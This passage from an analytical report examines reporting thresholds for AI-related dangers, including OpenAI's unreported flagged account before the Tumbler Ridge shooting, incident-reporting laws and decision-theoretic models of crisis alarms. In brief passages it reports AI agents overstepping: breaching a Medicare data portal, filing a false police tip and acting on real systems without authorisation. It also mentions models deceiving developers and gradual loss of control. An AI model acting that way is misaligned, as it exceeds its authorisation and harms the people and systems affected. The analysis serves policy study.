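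O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police if the company discovered it today. That statement is hard to assess because the people who made it knew what had happened since, and OpenAI has not published its detailed criteria.

### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI denies

OpenAI admits that it flagged the account and considered referring it to the police, but did not. The dispute is over who decided, and why. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He did not mention any recommendation from staff.

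The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first lawsuit against OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Seven families sued in California in April. Their suits allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o model played a crucial role in the events, and one complaint adds that the company failed to act on the second account (Michigan Public, 2026).

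Thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, their main new allegation is that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP, but the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them with Altman's approval. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but has no direct proof yet.

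Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false". He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether some reviewers had recommended a referral.

British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested any of these allegations. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the victims' cases, saying they belong in British Columbia (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has also argued that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books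 and video games (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

If the plaintiffs are right about public relations, the case would be a clear example of a personal or corporate cost raising a threshold. If Kwon is right, OpenAI may have applied an overly strict rule in good faith, or the evidence may have been weaker than it looks now. The conversations should help show how strong the evidence was. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to make them public in early December 2026. Most redactions are to be removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Only internal messages, however, are likely to show motives. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has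 also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, but The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order.

Whatever the motive, the approval process may have mattered. If investigators needed a manager's consent to alert the authorities, even a dozen worried reviewers could not have lowered the company's threshold for doing so.

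British Columbia's claim about one telephone call also depends on how the police would have responded. They might have visited the home and removed any weapons, or found no grounds to act. OpenAI has not said how many other users had conversations that looked just as bad in June 2025 but harmed nobody, which could help put the case in proportion.

### The cost of a needless report

A needless referral mainly harms the user. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Would open communication from Open AI have helped prevent this tragedy?* reports OpenAI's argument that a police visit can distress a young person and their family. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a case in Brazil with much more serious consequences. OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to the Brazilian authorities. The police accused him of discussing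 plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers, and he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. The farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. It is unclear whether the referral saved the child's life or led to the jailing of a man who would never have acted.

Privacy concerns also extend to users who are never reported. A commentator in The Tyee (2026), who studies how AI systems should respond to vulnerable people, argues that people tell chatbots about their distress because the conversation feels private, and that the most vulnerable may stop if they expect the company to monitor them and call the police under criteria they can't see. The commentator adds that nobody has studied this effect for chatbots.

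The closest evidence is the study of therapists with a duty to warn, whose dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in them. ChatGPT may do less than a therapist to calm a violent user, but the company also loses the chance to detect users who stop confiding in the chatbot. News of a justified arrest could deter users as much as news of a mistaken one, so this harm does not depend on whether a given referral is correct. It belongs in the cost of reporting, C in the forecasters' rule C/(eL), and it grows with the number of reports and the attention they get.

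The company bears little of the harm from a false alarm, since a user whom the police visit for no good reason may never learn who sent them and would struggle to sue. In June 2025, missing a real threat also seemed to carry little risk for the company. The Next Web notes that Canada has no law requiring AI companies to report threats, and CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, blames Parliament for failing to set any clear rules. A lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer calls failure to warn a real legal theory "and a difficult one". Outsiders would not normally have known that OpenAI had flagged a particular killer.

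Dozens of lawsuits have since made a miss far more expensive, while a needless referral costs the company about as much as before. The model of bank fines predicts a lower threshold here and, if the penalties are high enough, defensive reporting. The lawsuits may also discourage companies from looking for danger, because the plaintiffs' strongest point is that OpenAI's own system detected the danger. Government of British Columbia (2026) has asked Ottawa for reporting thresholds that would apply to all AI companies in Canada. Such a rule would also have to require some scanning, or it would fall hardest on the companies that scan most.

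### Two hundred referrals

In April, two months after the shooting, OpenAI described its current procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems flag conversations. Trained staff read these in context and pass a limited number of serious cases to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is almost the same as in the older rule, so most of the change must be in how staff apply it.

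OpenAI needs several stages of screening because attackers are rare among its users. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them will carry out a serious attack in the coming year. Software that flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else will flag 45 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people. If staff then refer 80% of the flagged attackers and 0.1% of the flagged harmless people to the police, the police receive 36 correct referrals and about 500 false ones. About 7% of the referrals are correct, even though both stages are very accurate.

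On 30 October OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned specific victims, how many led to charges, or how many it had made in any earlier quarter. It linked to news reports of two cases, one of them the Brazilian farmer's.

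Without an earlier figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals rose. Even if they did, the cause might be more users, better detection or a lower threshold. Without knowing the outcomes, nobody can tell whether the extra referrals were worth making. Suppose the old rule would have produced 20 of the 200 referrals. If 60 of the other 180 concerned real attacks, the looser rule added two false alarms for each attack it caught, which almost anyone would accept. If only 2 of the 180 were real, it added 89 false alarms for each attack. Even that could be worthwhile, given the harm a school shooting does, but the case for it would depend on a careful estimate of the harm each referral does.

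Even OpenAI would find it hard to tell which referrals were right, because when the police visit someone and no attack follows, either the visit prevented an attack or none was coming. Missed attackers are easier to count. Whenever the police name an attacker, the company could check whether it had flagged that person and decided against a referral, as it did with Van Rootselaar. A yearly count of such cases, alongside the number of flagged users whom staff decided not to refer, would show how often an attack follows a decision not to refer.

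OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to any particular figures.

### Where American law compels a report

American law gives AI companies much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. A company that knows of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report face fines, which Congress raised in 2024 to as much as $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones. The law also protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports. Like banks handling suspicious payments, AI companies therefore risk a large penalty for missing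 a case and almost none for a false alarm.

OpenAI made 947 reports to the centre in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, up another 69%. The duty to report did not begin in those years, so it can't by itself explain the increase. OpenAI also gained many users over the period and added products that accept images, and both would increase reports even if its threshold for reporting stayed the same. The higher fines took effect at the start of the rise and may have contributed, but the totals don't separate their effect from the others.

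Reports also don't correspond one-to-one with offenders. In its figures for early 2025, OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on the most serious cases. The 75,027 reports covered 74,559 pieces of content, some counted more than once.

OpenAI sends more reports about child abuse in a day than it sent to the police about violence in a quarter, if the latest half-year is typical. Much of the difference comes from the evidence. Possessing an abuse image is already a crime, and software can often match a file to known material, so staff seldom have to predict what a user will do. With a violent conversation, they have to predict whether the user will act. Abuse reports also go to NCMEC, which reviews them before sending them to the police, so a mistaken report can do less damage. No equivalent body reviews violent threats.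 If one did, a company could report threats at a lower probability of violence without sending officers to anyone's home.

The law requires companies to report abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by searching less, and the Tumbler Ridge suits may widen this loophole.

### When the company's own system causes the trouble

An AI company may also have to report its own product's actions. AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, sometimes do things nobody asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the company did not tell the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In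 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

Both notices were late, but an alarm threshold can't be inferred from the delays because they include time spent finding out what the agent had done. An investigator would need to know when someone at the company first understood what had happened, since only the delay after that reflects a decision to wait.

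A company that knows its agent has broken into a system is certain of the danger, so it should have little fear of raising a false alarm. But to raise the alarm, it must admit what its agent did. Suppose that disclosure would do the company 2 units of harm through bad press and investigations, and that concealment would do 8 if outsiders found out. The company does better to disclose only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 25%. Adding a legal penalty of 12 for discovered concealment would lower that threshold to 10%. Minor incidents on obscure websites are the least likely to be discovered, so a company that follows its private interest will conceal those first, even though they may give the earliest warning of what its agents can do.

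### What three laws charge for silence

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring AI incidents to be reported. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires reports from the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

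| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
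| Fine for an honest report that proves needless | None | None | None |

All three laws penalise false or misleading statements, but none penalises a good-faith report of an incident that turns out to be harmless. The formal penalties favour reporting as strongly as they do for banks, although the informal consequences of disclosure, such as investigations and lost customers, discourage it.

The American fines are too small to change that balance much. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million in California and $600 million in Europe. If lawsuits and lost customers after a concealed incident would cost the company $500 million, the Californian fine would add 0.2% to that. The American laws may have more effect by making silence unlawful, because plaintiffs and journalists will find a broken legal duty easier to explain than a poor judgment.

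The laws also barely cover cases like Tumbler Ridge. SB 53 concerns what happens to a model and the catastrophic harm it might do, so a single user's violent conversations would not count as an incident. On the published facts, the Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip may not count either, since nobody has reported a death or injury from them. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls would count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

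### Ten incidents and one set of criteria

Whether such triggers catch the incidents that matter depends partly on their wording. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined this with its own eight criteria, drawn from AI law and from older systems for outbreaks, nuclear accidents and bank failures. The criteria form a flowchart that covers, among other things, whether AI helped to cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could spread across borders and whether it was a near miss. The flowchart labels an incident "escalate" if it needs an international response, "alert" if other countries should know about it, and "discard" otherwise.

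They applied the flowchart to ten incidents and varied the details to see when the result would change. Five came out as "escalate", including a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool and a Russian network of fake news sites. Two came out as "alert", including an exposed database that security researchers entered in under three minutes. Three came out as "discard": an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role; the reported Israeli use of AI to choose targets, which falls under a military exemption; and Tumbler Ridge.

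Gomez and colleagues excluded Tumbler Ridge because they treated ChatGPT as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as one of its causes. The lawsuits dispute this, and the released conversations may show who is right. Their flowchart is only for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so the result does not imply that OpenAI was right to stay silent. It shows that a system built for incidents that AI causes will miss those that an AI company only foresees.

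The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an obvious link to AI, but poorly for harm that builds up from many small cases. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent, but no single image would have crossed the severity threshold. The incident qualified for escalation only because one criterion allows assessors to group cases with a common cause. OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts raised the same problem.

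Gomez and colleagues found the same weaknesses in existing law, often without such a remedy. SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly require companies to report only after harm has happened. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which a thief could use to run it) counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft within hours and never learn what the thief did next. In the threshold formula, a duty that begins only when harm is certain has a threshold of 100%, which would be optimal only if reporting a real danger saved society no more than it cost. WHO's rules, by contrast, require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

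SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below that threshold. The EU's wording is flawed because it refers to "serious harm to a person's health" and to breaches of fundamental rights, which a developer can't measure from its own data. Gomez and colleagues prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use measures that a firm can check, such as whether a failure affected more than 10% of its users or lasted more than 24 hours.

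For harms that never stop, such as the effect of chatbots on vulnerable users, an alarm triggered by the presence of harm would sound constantly or never. One proposal is for companies to report unusual changes in the rate of harm instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Developers would have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously. At present, each publishes occasional figures using its own definitions.

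The test used only incidents that had already attracted attention, and the same team wrote and applied the criteria, making judgment calls that others might make differently. The sample contained no ordinary harmless events, such as a routine software fault that looked alarming for an hour. A rule that required companies to report everything would have caught all ten incidents, because the test could reveal under-detection but not how many needless reports a set of criteria would produce.

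Looser triggers would also leave the company to decide whether one had been met. Gomez and colleagues observe that developers are usually the only people who can see an AI danger early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, similarly complained to Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. A regulator checking a company's threshold would need access to the cases the company decided not to report.

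## Estimating the gap for AI crisis triggers

A regulator needs a way to judge whether a company's reporting threshold is right, even if it can read every case the company decided not to report. A government checking its own plan for an AI emergency has the same need. Either could estimate society's cost ratio and the decision-maker's separately for each step in the plan, then compare them. Few organisations that issue warnings do anything like this. In *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings*, Economou, Stephenson and colleagues call most operational warning systems heuristic, meaning that nobody has formally defined them, although researchers had proposed a decision-theoretic method for floods more than 20 years earlier. Economists who try to predict financial crises do build the cost of each error into their alarms, and their models are a good starting point.

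### Loss functions for financial crises

Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, looked for signs that a boom in property and share prices would be costly. They chose booms partly because there have been too few banking crises to study. In data for 18 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, they found 45 booms with enough later data to classify. They counted 29 as costly because GDP growth over the following three years fell at least three percentage points short of its potential. They tested 89 indicators, such as the ratio of private credit to GDP. Each indicator gives a warning when it rises above a chosen percentile of its own past values.

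To compare the indicators, they wrote down what a central banker loses from each kind of error:

L = θ × (share of costly booms missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of harmless periods with a false alarm).

The weight θ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the central banker minds missing a boom. Without an indicator, the central banker can either never act, and lose θ, or always act, and lose 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if L is below both. Suppose an indicator misses 40% of costly booms and gives false alarms in 25% of harmless periods. At a θ of 0.5, L is 0.325, which is below 0.5, so the indicator helps. At a θ of 0.2, L is 0.28, which is above 0.2, so the central banker would do better never to act. Alessi and Detken found that the best indicators, which track credit and money across many countries, helped only policymakers who weighted the two errors fairly evenly.

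In a footnote, they explain why they think θ is below 0.5 for most central bankers. The public-spirited reason is that a central bank can cushion a crash afterwards with low interest rates and emergency loans. The other reasons are personal. A central banker who "spoiled the party" over a false alarm would face public anger, and one who correctly prevented a crash might still be criticised because nobody saw it happen. The chance of this criticism is g in the visibility formula.

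θ weights error rates, not individual errors, so an official with a θ below 0.5 may still treat a miss as worse than a false alarm. *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems* (Sarlin, 2013) adds the base rate. The weight on one miss relative to one false alarm is then θ/(1 − θ) multiplied by the odds against a crisis. If costly booms follow 5% of the periods under review, a central banker with a θ of 0.4 treats a miss as (0.4/0.6) × 19, or about 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The matching alarm threshold is a 7.3% probability of a crisis.

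Alessi and Detken (2014), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, object that results from Sarlin's version change too much with small changes in the preference weight. The weight's scale may be part of the problem, since moving it only from 0.98 to 0.995 raises the cost ratio from 49 to 199 and cuts the threshold from 2% to 0.5%. Asking a policymaker for the ratio directly avoids this.

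Economists have also disagreed about when to set the threshold. They usually fit a model to past crises and then pick the threshold that would have worked best. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, show with simulated data and two existing crisis models that such a threshold drifts as new data arrive and tends to perform worse on future cases. They recommend fixing it in advance from preferences alone, so that an alarm goes off because the danger has changed rather than because someone has recalibrated the model. Under this rule, someone who puts 80% of the weight on misses and 20% on false alarms should act when the probability of a crisis reaches 20%, regardless of the model's results.

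The drawback of using these models to estimate the gap is that their weights, as Sarlin and von Schweinitz describe them, cover "economic and political costs" together. A central banker asked for a single weight will give a blend of R_S and R_P, and the model will use that blend.

### The step, the person and society's ratio

An estimate of the gap has to focus on one specific step and one official. Responding to an AI emergency can involve several steps, such as convening ministers or suspending a model. Each has its own threshold, and the same evidence may justify the first but not the second. The relevant official is whoever can block the step, which is the one with the highest threshold if several must approve it.

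Calculating R_S, which is eL/C − 1 under the forecasters' rule, then requires three figures: the cost of the step (C), the loss from the crisis (L) and the share of that loss the step would avert (e). Official definitions suggest a minimum for L. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) define an AI catastrophe as an event expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, a threshold they say matches both Chinese disaster planning and Californian law.

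The share averted, e, is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether the government can do anything useful after the alarm. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) listed 65 things a government might need to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off a rogue system's computing power, and rated 13 of them against a range of scenarios. They judged that a competent government could improvise only one of the 13. Some scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single missing capability could defeat the whole response. They regard these ratings as preliminary, but the ratings suggest that e may be close to zero in an unprepared country. That would raise R_S, so a high threshold for expensive steps may be right until the country prepares.

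Uncertainty about who is responsible also lowers e. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises run by the research organisation RAND, in which players acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players wanted to confront China if it was behind the attack but cooperate with it if the attacker was a rogue AI, and they could not do both. Suppose the response to a rogue AI would avert $10 billion in losses, but there is only a 40% chance that a rogue AI is behind a real attack. If the response does nothing against other attackers, it averts $4 billion on average. If it costs $2 billion, its optimal threshold is then 50% instead of 20%.

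### Four ways to estimate the decision-maker's ratio

**Penalty schedules.** Much of a company's R_P can be estimated from the law and the company's accounts. Suppose a firm faces a $1 million fine for concealing an incident, regulators would discover one in five concealed incidents, and a report costs $2,000 in staff time. The expected fine is $200,000, so the firm should report once the probability that the incident is real exceeds 1%, which makes R_P about 100. The calculation should also include investigations and bad press after a report, which rules can reduce. Zhang and colleagues note that under the EU's code of practice, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

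**Surveys.** Few of the penalties officials face are set in advance, so researchers have to estimate them by asking people what they would do. Questions about dismissal are more useful than blame ratings because chances of dismissal can be divided to give a ratio. Some members of the public could read about an official who convened ministers needlessly, and others about one who failed to convene them before a disaster. Both groups would say whether the official should resign. If 40% say yes after the miss and 5% after the needless meeting, R_P is about 8, provided the chance of dismissal is proportional to the share who say yes. Researchers could measure g with a third description, in which the meeting worked and no disaster followed. Serving officials could answer the same questions.

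RAND's exercises last two hours and need no preparation, so a government could repeat them often. The organisers designed them to find out what information, capabilities and plans players wanted, but they could also measure thresholds by giving players a probability that rises in stages and recording when each would act. Telling half the groups that a committee of inquiry will question them by name afterwards would show how far expected blame shifts their thresholds. The results would depend on who plays. Of the 50 people in the four RAND exercises, 17 were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts who have never had to defend such a decision.

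**Past decisions.** An old file that records a probability and a decision not to act on it puts an upper limit on the official's ratio of the harm from a missed crisis to the harm from a false alarm. An official who read that there was a 3% chance of a serious attack and did not call a meeting was using a ratio of no more than about 32. Like any inferred ratio, this one mixes public and private concerns, so it is only a check on the other estimates.

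The four methods will give different estimates. For an official who can convene ministers, a survey might give 8, an exercise might give 3, and a past decision might imply at most 32. The result is therefore a range from 3 to 32, which corresponds to a personal threshold between 3% and 25%.

### Three triggers worked through

The table applies the method to three decisions with illustrative figures. In the first, an official can convene ministers for $5 million, averting $10 billion of losses if the crisis is real. In the second, a regulator can suspend a widely used AI model for $2 billion and avert the same loss. The regulator expects to lose the job after either error, so R_P is 1. In the third, a company can report an incident. A needless report costs society $100,000, and failing to report a serious incident costs society $2 million.

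The lower rows show the estimated loss from the gap. The estimates assume a d′ of 2 and use the same normal curves as the earlier worked example. The number of situations is lower and the base rate is higher than in that example, because far fewer cases reach a proposal to suspend a model and those that do are more often real.

| | Convening ministers | Suspending a model | Reporting an incident |
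|---|---|---|---|
| R_S | 1,999 | 4 | 20 |
| Socially optimal threshold | 0.05% | 20% | 4.8% |
| R_P | 8 | 1 | 100 |
| Personal threshold | 11% | 50% | 1% |
| Threshold gap (R_S/R_P) | 250 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Situations per year | 20 | 1 every 2 years | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| Extra loss per situation | $7.0 million | $99 million | $7,000 |
| Extra loss per year | $141 million | $49 million | $7 million |

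The gap is a ratio of odds, so for the ministers it is 1,999/8, or about 250. Dividing one percentage by the other would give 222.

When an official should act but stays silent, the expected cost in a single case is p × eL − C. At a 5% chance of a crisis, the official with an 11% threshold does not convene ministers, which costs $495 million on average. At a 35% chance, failing to suspend the model costs $1.5 billion on average.

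The size of the gap is a poor measure of the harm it does. The regulator's fourfold gap does about 14 times as much harm per situation as the official's 250-fold gap, because each decision to suspend has much higher stakes. The official's gap does more harm per year only because the official faces 40 times as many situations. Under the optimal policy, ministers would meet about five times a year, nearly always over a false alarm.

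The company errs in the opposite direction. Of 1,000 suspicious events in a year, 10 are serious. At the optimal threshold, the company would report about 6 of these along with 36 harmless ones. At its own threshold, it reports about 8 of the serious events and 158 of the harmless ones. Compared with the optimum, it makes roughly 47 needless reports for each additional serious event it reports, when society should accept no more than 20.

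The first example is the most favourable to early action, because a meeting averts harm only if ministers then act. Suppose ministers would recognise and act on only one real crisis in ten, by suspending the model at a cost of $2 billion. The meeting would then avert $800 million on average. Suppose also that one needless meeting in a hundred leads to a needless suspension, which adds $20 million to the average cost of a false alarm. R_S falls to about 32, the optimal threshold rises to 3%, and the gap shrinks from 250 to 4, which still leaves the official too slow to act.

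### Why the cheapest step can have the widest gap

Between the first two examples, R_S falls by a factor of 500, from 1,999 to 4, while R_P falls only by a factor of 8. A needless suspension does society 400 times as much harm as a needless meeting, but it doesn't embarrass the official 400 times as much. As steps get less drastic, the harm to society from a false alarm shrinks almost to nothing, but the embarrassment does not. An official who woke ministers for nothing may suffer nearly as much as one who made a far more harmful mistake, since colleagues remember the wasted night and not how little harm it did.

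An official is too slow whenever eL/C is greater than 1 + R_P. For the meeting, eL/C is 2,000, far above 9. For the suspension, it is 5, only modestly above 2. Personal costs are therefore most likely to delay the cheap early steps in an emergency plan, although these seem to need the least attention. A natural remedy is to reduce the embarrassment. If the plan requires a meeting whenever the assessed probability passes 0.05%, the official can point to the rule.

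The direction of the gap can reverse between steps because different people punish each error. Companies are fined for silence, while colleagues, politicians and investors tend to punish needless disruption. The direction can also reverse within a single step, even if the law stays the same. In the penalty example, the firm's only cost of reporting was $2,000 in staff time, which gave an R_P of about 100. If each report also brings $50,000 of bad press and lost business, the firm's threshold rises from 1% to 26% and R_P falls to 2.8. With an R_S of 20, the gap rises from 0.2 to 7, so the firm goes from reporting too readily to reporting too late.

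### Probabilities nobody agrees on

No one has a reliable base rate for AI crises. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms, and Mengesha and colleagues report that forecasts of when particular AI capabilities will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. But the thresholds in the table don't depend on the base rate. A decision-maker needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If one expert puts the chance of a crisis at 0.1% and another at 10%, both figures justify convening ministers but not suspending the model.

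The base rate does affect the estimated harm. If 1 in 10,000 of the situations reviewed were real crises, instead of 1 in 1,000, the extra loss from the official's reluctance to call a meeting would fall from $141 million a year to about $8 million, but the gap would still be 250. An agency could reasonably use the yearly loss to decide which gaps to fix first, but not to decide whether a gap exists.

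According to Mengesha and colleagues, the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are less likely than 1 in 100,000 years or more than two years away. A single cutoff cannot suit every precaution. For a precaution that costs $5 million a year, a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 is right only if the precaution would avert a $500 billion loss, and too high if it would avert a larger one.

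### Disputed losses and few past events

Losses are as disputed as probabilities, but the direction of the gap can stay the same even when the loss estimate is far off. If the meeting averted only $100 million instead of $10 billion, R_S would be 19 and the gap would still be 2.4. The gap for the suspension is much more sensitive to the loss estimate. If the suspension averted $4 billion instead of $10 billion, R_S would be 1 and the gap would disappear. The next table gives wide ranges for each input and the smallest and largest gaps they allow.

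| | Range for R_S | Range for R_P | Range for the gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convening ministers (costs $2–20 million, averts $1–100 billion) | 49 to 50,000 | 3 to 30 | 1.6 to 17,000 | Too late |
| Suspending a model (costs $1–4 billion, averts $5–20 billion) | 0.25 to 19 | 0.5 to 3 | 0.08 to 38 | Unknown |
| Reporting, if only silence costs the firm anything much | 5 to 50 | 30 to 300 | 0.02 to 1.7 | Probably too ready |

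For the meeting, the gap could be anywhere from 2 to 10,000, but the official is too slow across that whole range. A government could therefore lower the threshold for calling the meeting without settling anything else. For the suspension, an inquiry could only guess whether the regulator was too cautious or too hasty. Further research there would be most useful if it narrowed the estimate of C, which would also help a regulator decide whether to suspend. Players in the RAND exercises asked for this information because they were unsure what side effects their emergency measures would have on the economy and society.

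There have been few real AI emergencies, so it is hard to learn how often warning signs are followed by one. Economists had the same problem with banking crises, and studied booms because they are more common. Near misses and minor incidents could serve the same purpose for AI if organisations recorded them. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. This supplies more cases and removes one personal reason not to report them.

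Tests on AI models are another substitute, but a long run of clean results may prove less than it appears to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats releasing an unsafe model as the miss and delaying a release unnecessarily as the false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe, the developer needs 915 trials without a failure when the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. The number of trials depends only on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so an evaluator whose personal ratio was 10 instead of 100 would still run about half as many. Someone reading the test report would see a few hundred clean results and no sign of the lower standard.

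### Evidence that arrives one incident at a time

Loss of control over AI may happen without any single event that clearly marks it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, think it is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once, as AI systems gain influence over social and economic decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology, which also published their paper, discusses several incidents in a later piece, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. In these incidents, frontier models broke through their boundaries and acted on real systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Hugging Face, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported them within a few weeks of one another. Each such incident changes the probability of loss of control only a little, so an official can always wait for another before raising the alarm.

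The threshold gap determines how long officials wait. Suppose the probability of a serious crisis starts at 0.01%, and each incident is three times as likely if a crisis is coming as if it is not, so every incident triples the odds. Ministers should meet when the probability passes 0.05%, after the second incident, but they wait until it passes 11%, after the seventh. The regulator should suspend the model after the eighth incident and does so after the ninth. In general, if each incident multiplies the odds by k, a gap of G delays the alarm by about ln(G)/ln(k) incidents. If incidents come once a month and each triples the odds, a gap of 250 means a delay of about five months.

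This assumes the incidents are independent. An official learns little more from five reports of the same flaw in one model than from one report, and will act too soon if he counts all five. But an official who judges each incident alone, starting again from 0.01% every time, will never act.

Waiting can also be sensible. If the evidence will be much clearer next week, staying silent today risks only the harm from a week's delay. Suppose that delay would reduce the averted loss by $1 billion, and that next week's evidence would settle the question. Weighing that $1 billion against the $5 million wasted on a needless meeting gives a threshold for meeting now of 0.5% instead of 0.05%. The official's 11% is still far too high, but the gap is 25 instead of 250.

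### Credibility as part of the cost

Ministers who attend five pointless meetings a year may stop listening, which adds to the cost of a false alarm. This is also the excuse an official who fears embarrassment is most likely to offer, but an estimate can test it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a real crisis will arrive before ministers' trust recovers, and that a needless meeting makes them 5 percentage points less likely to respond to that crisis. The lost credibility then costs 0.02 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $10 million. Including this cost lowers R_S from 1,999 to 666 and the gap from 250 to 83.

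In the worst case, one needless meeting would make ministers ignore the next real warning. That would cost 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, lowering R_S to 49 and raising the optimal threshold to 2%. The gap would still be 6. With these figures, no loss of credibility from a single needless meeting could justify waiting for 11%. This conclusion would change if a crisis were very likely to arrive before trust recovered, but in that case ministers should be meeting regardless of the effect on credibility.

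### What AI crisis planners have and have not estimated

Planners have written a good deal about AI emergencies since 2025, much of it relevant to R_S. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues come closest to stating a threshold. They argue that even a 5% probability of the worst outcome should be enough to make loss of control a security priority, which implies a cost ratio of at least 19. But making something a priority is not a single step with a known cost. On the figures used here, 5% is a hundred times the probability at which ministers should meet and a quarter of the probability that would justify suspending a model.

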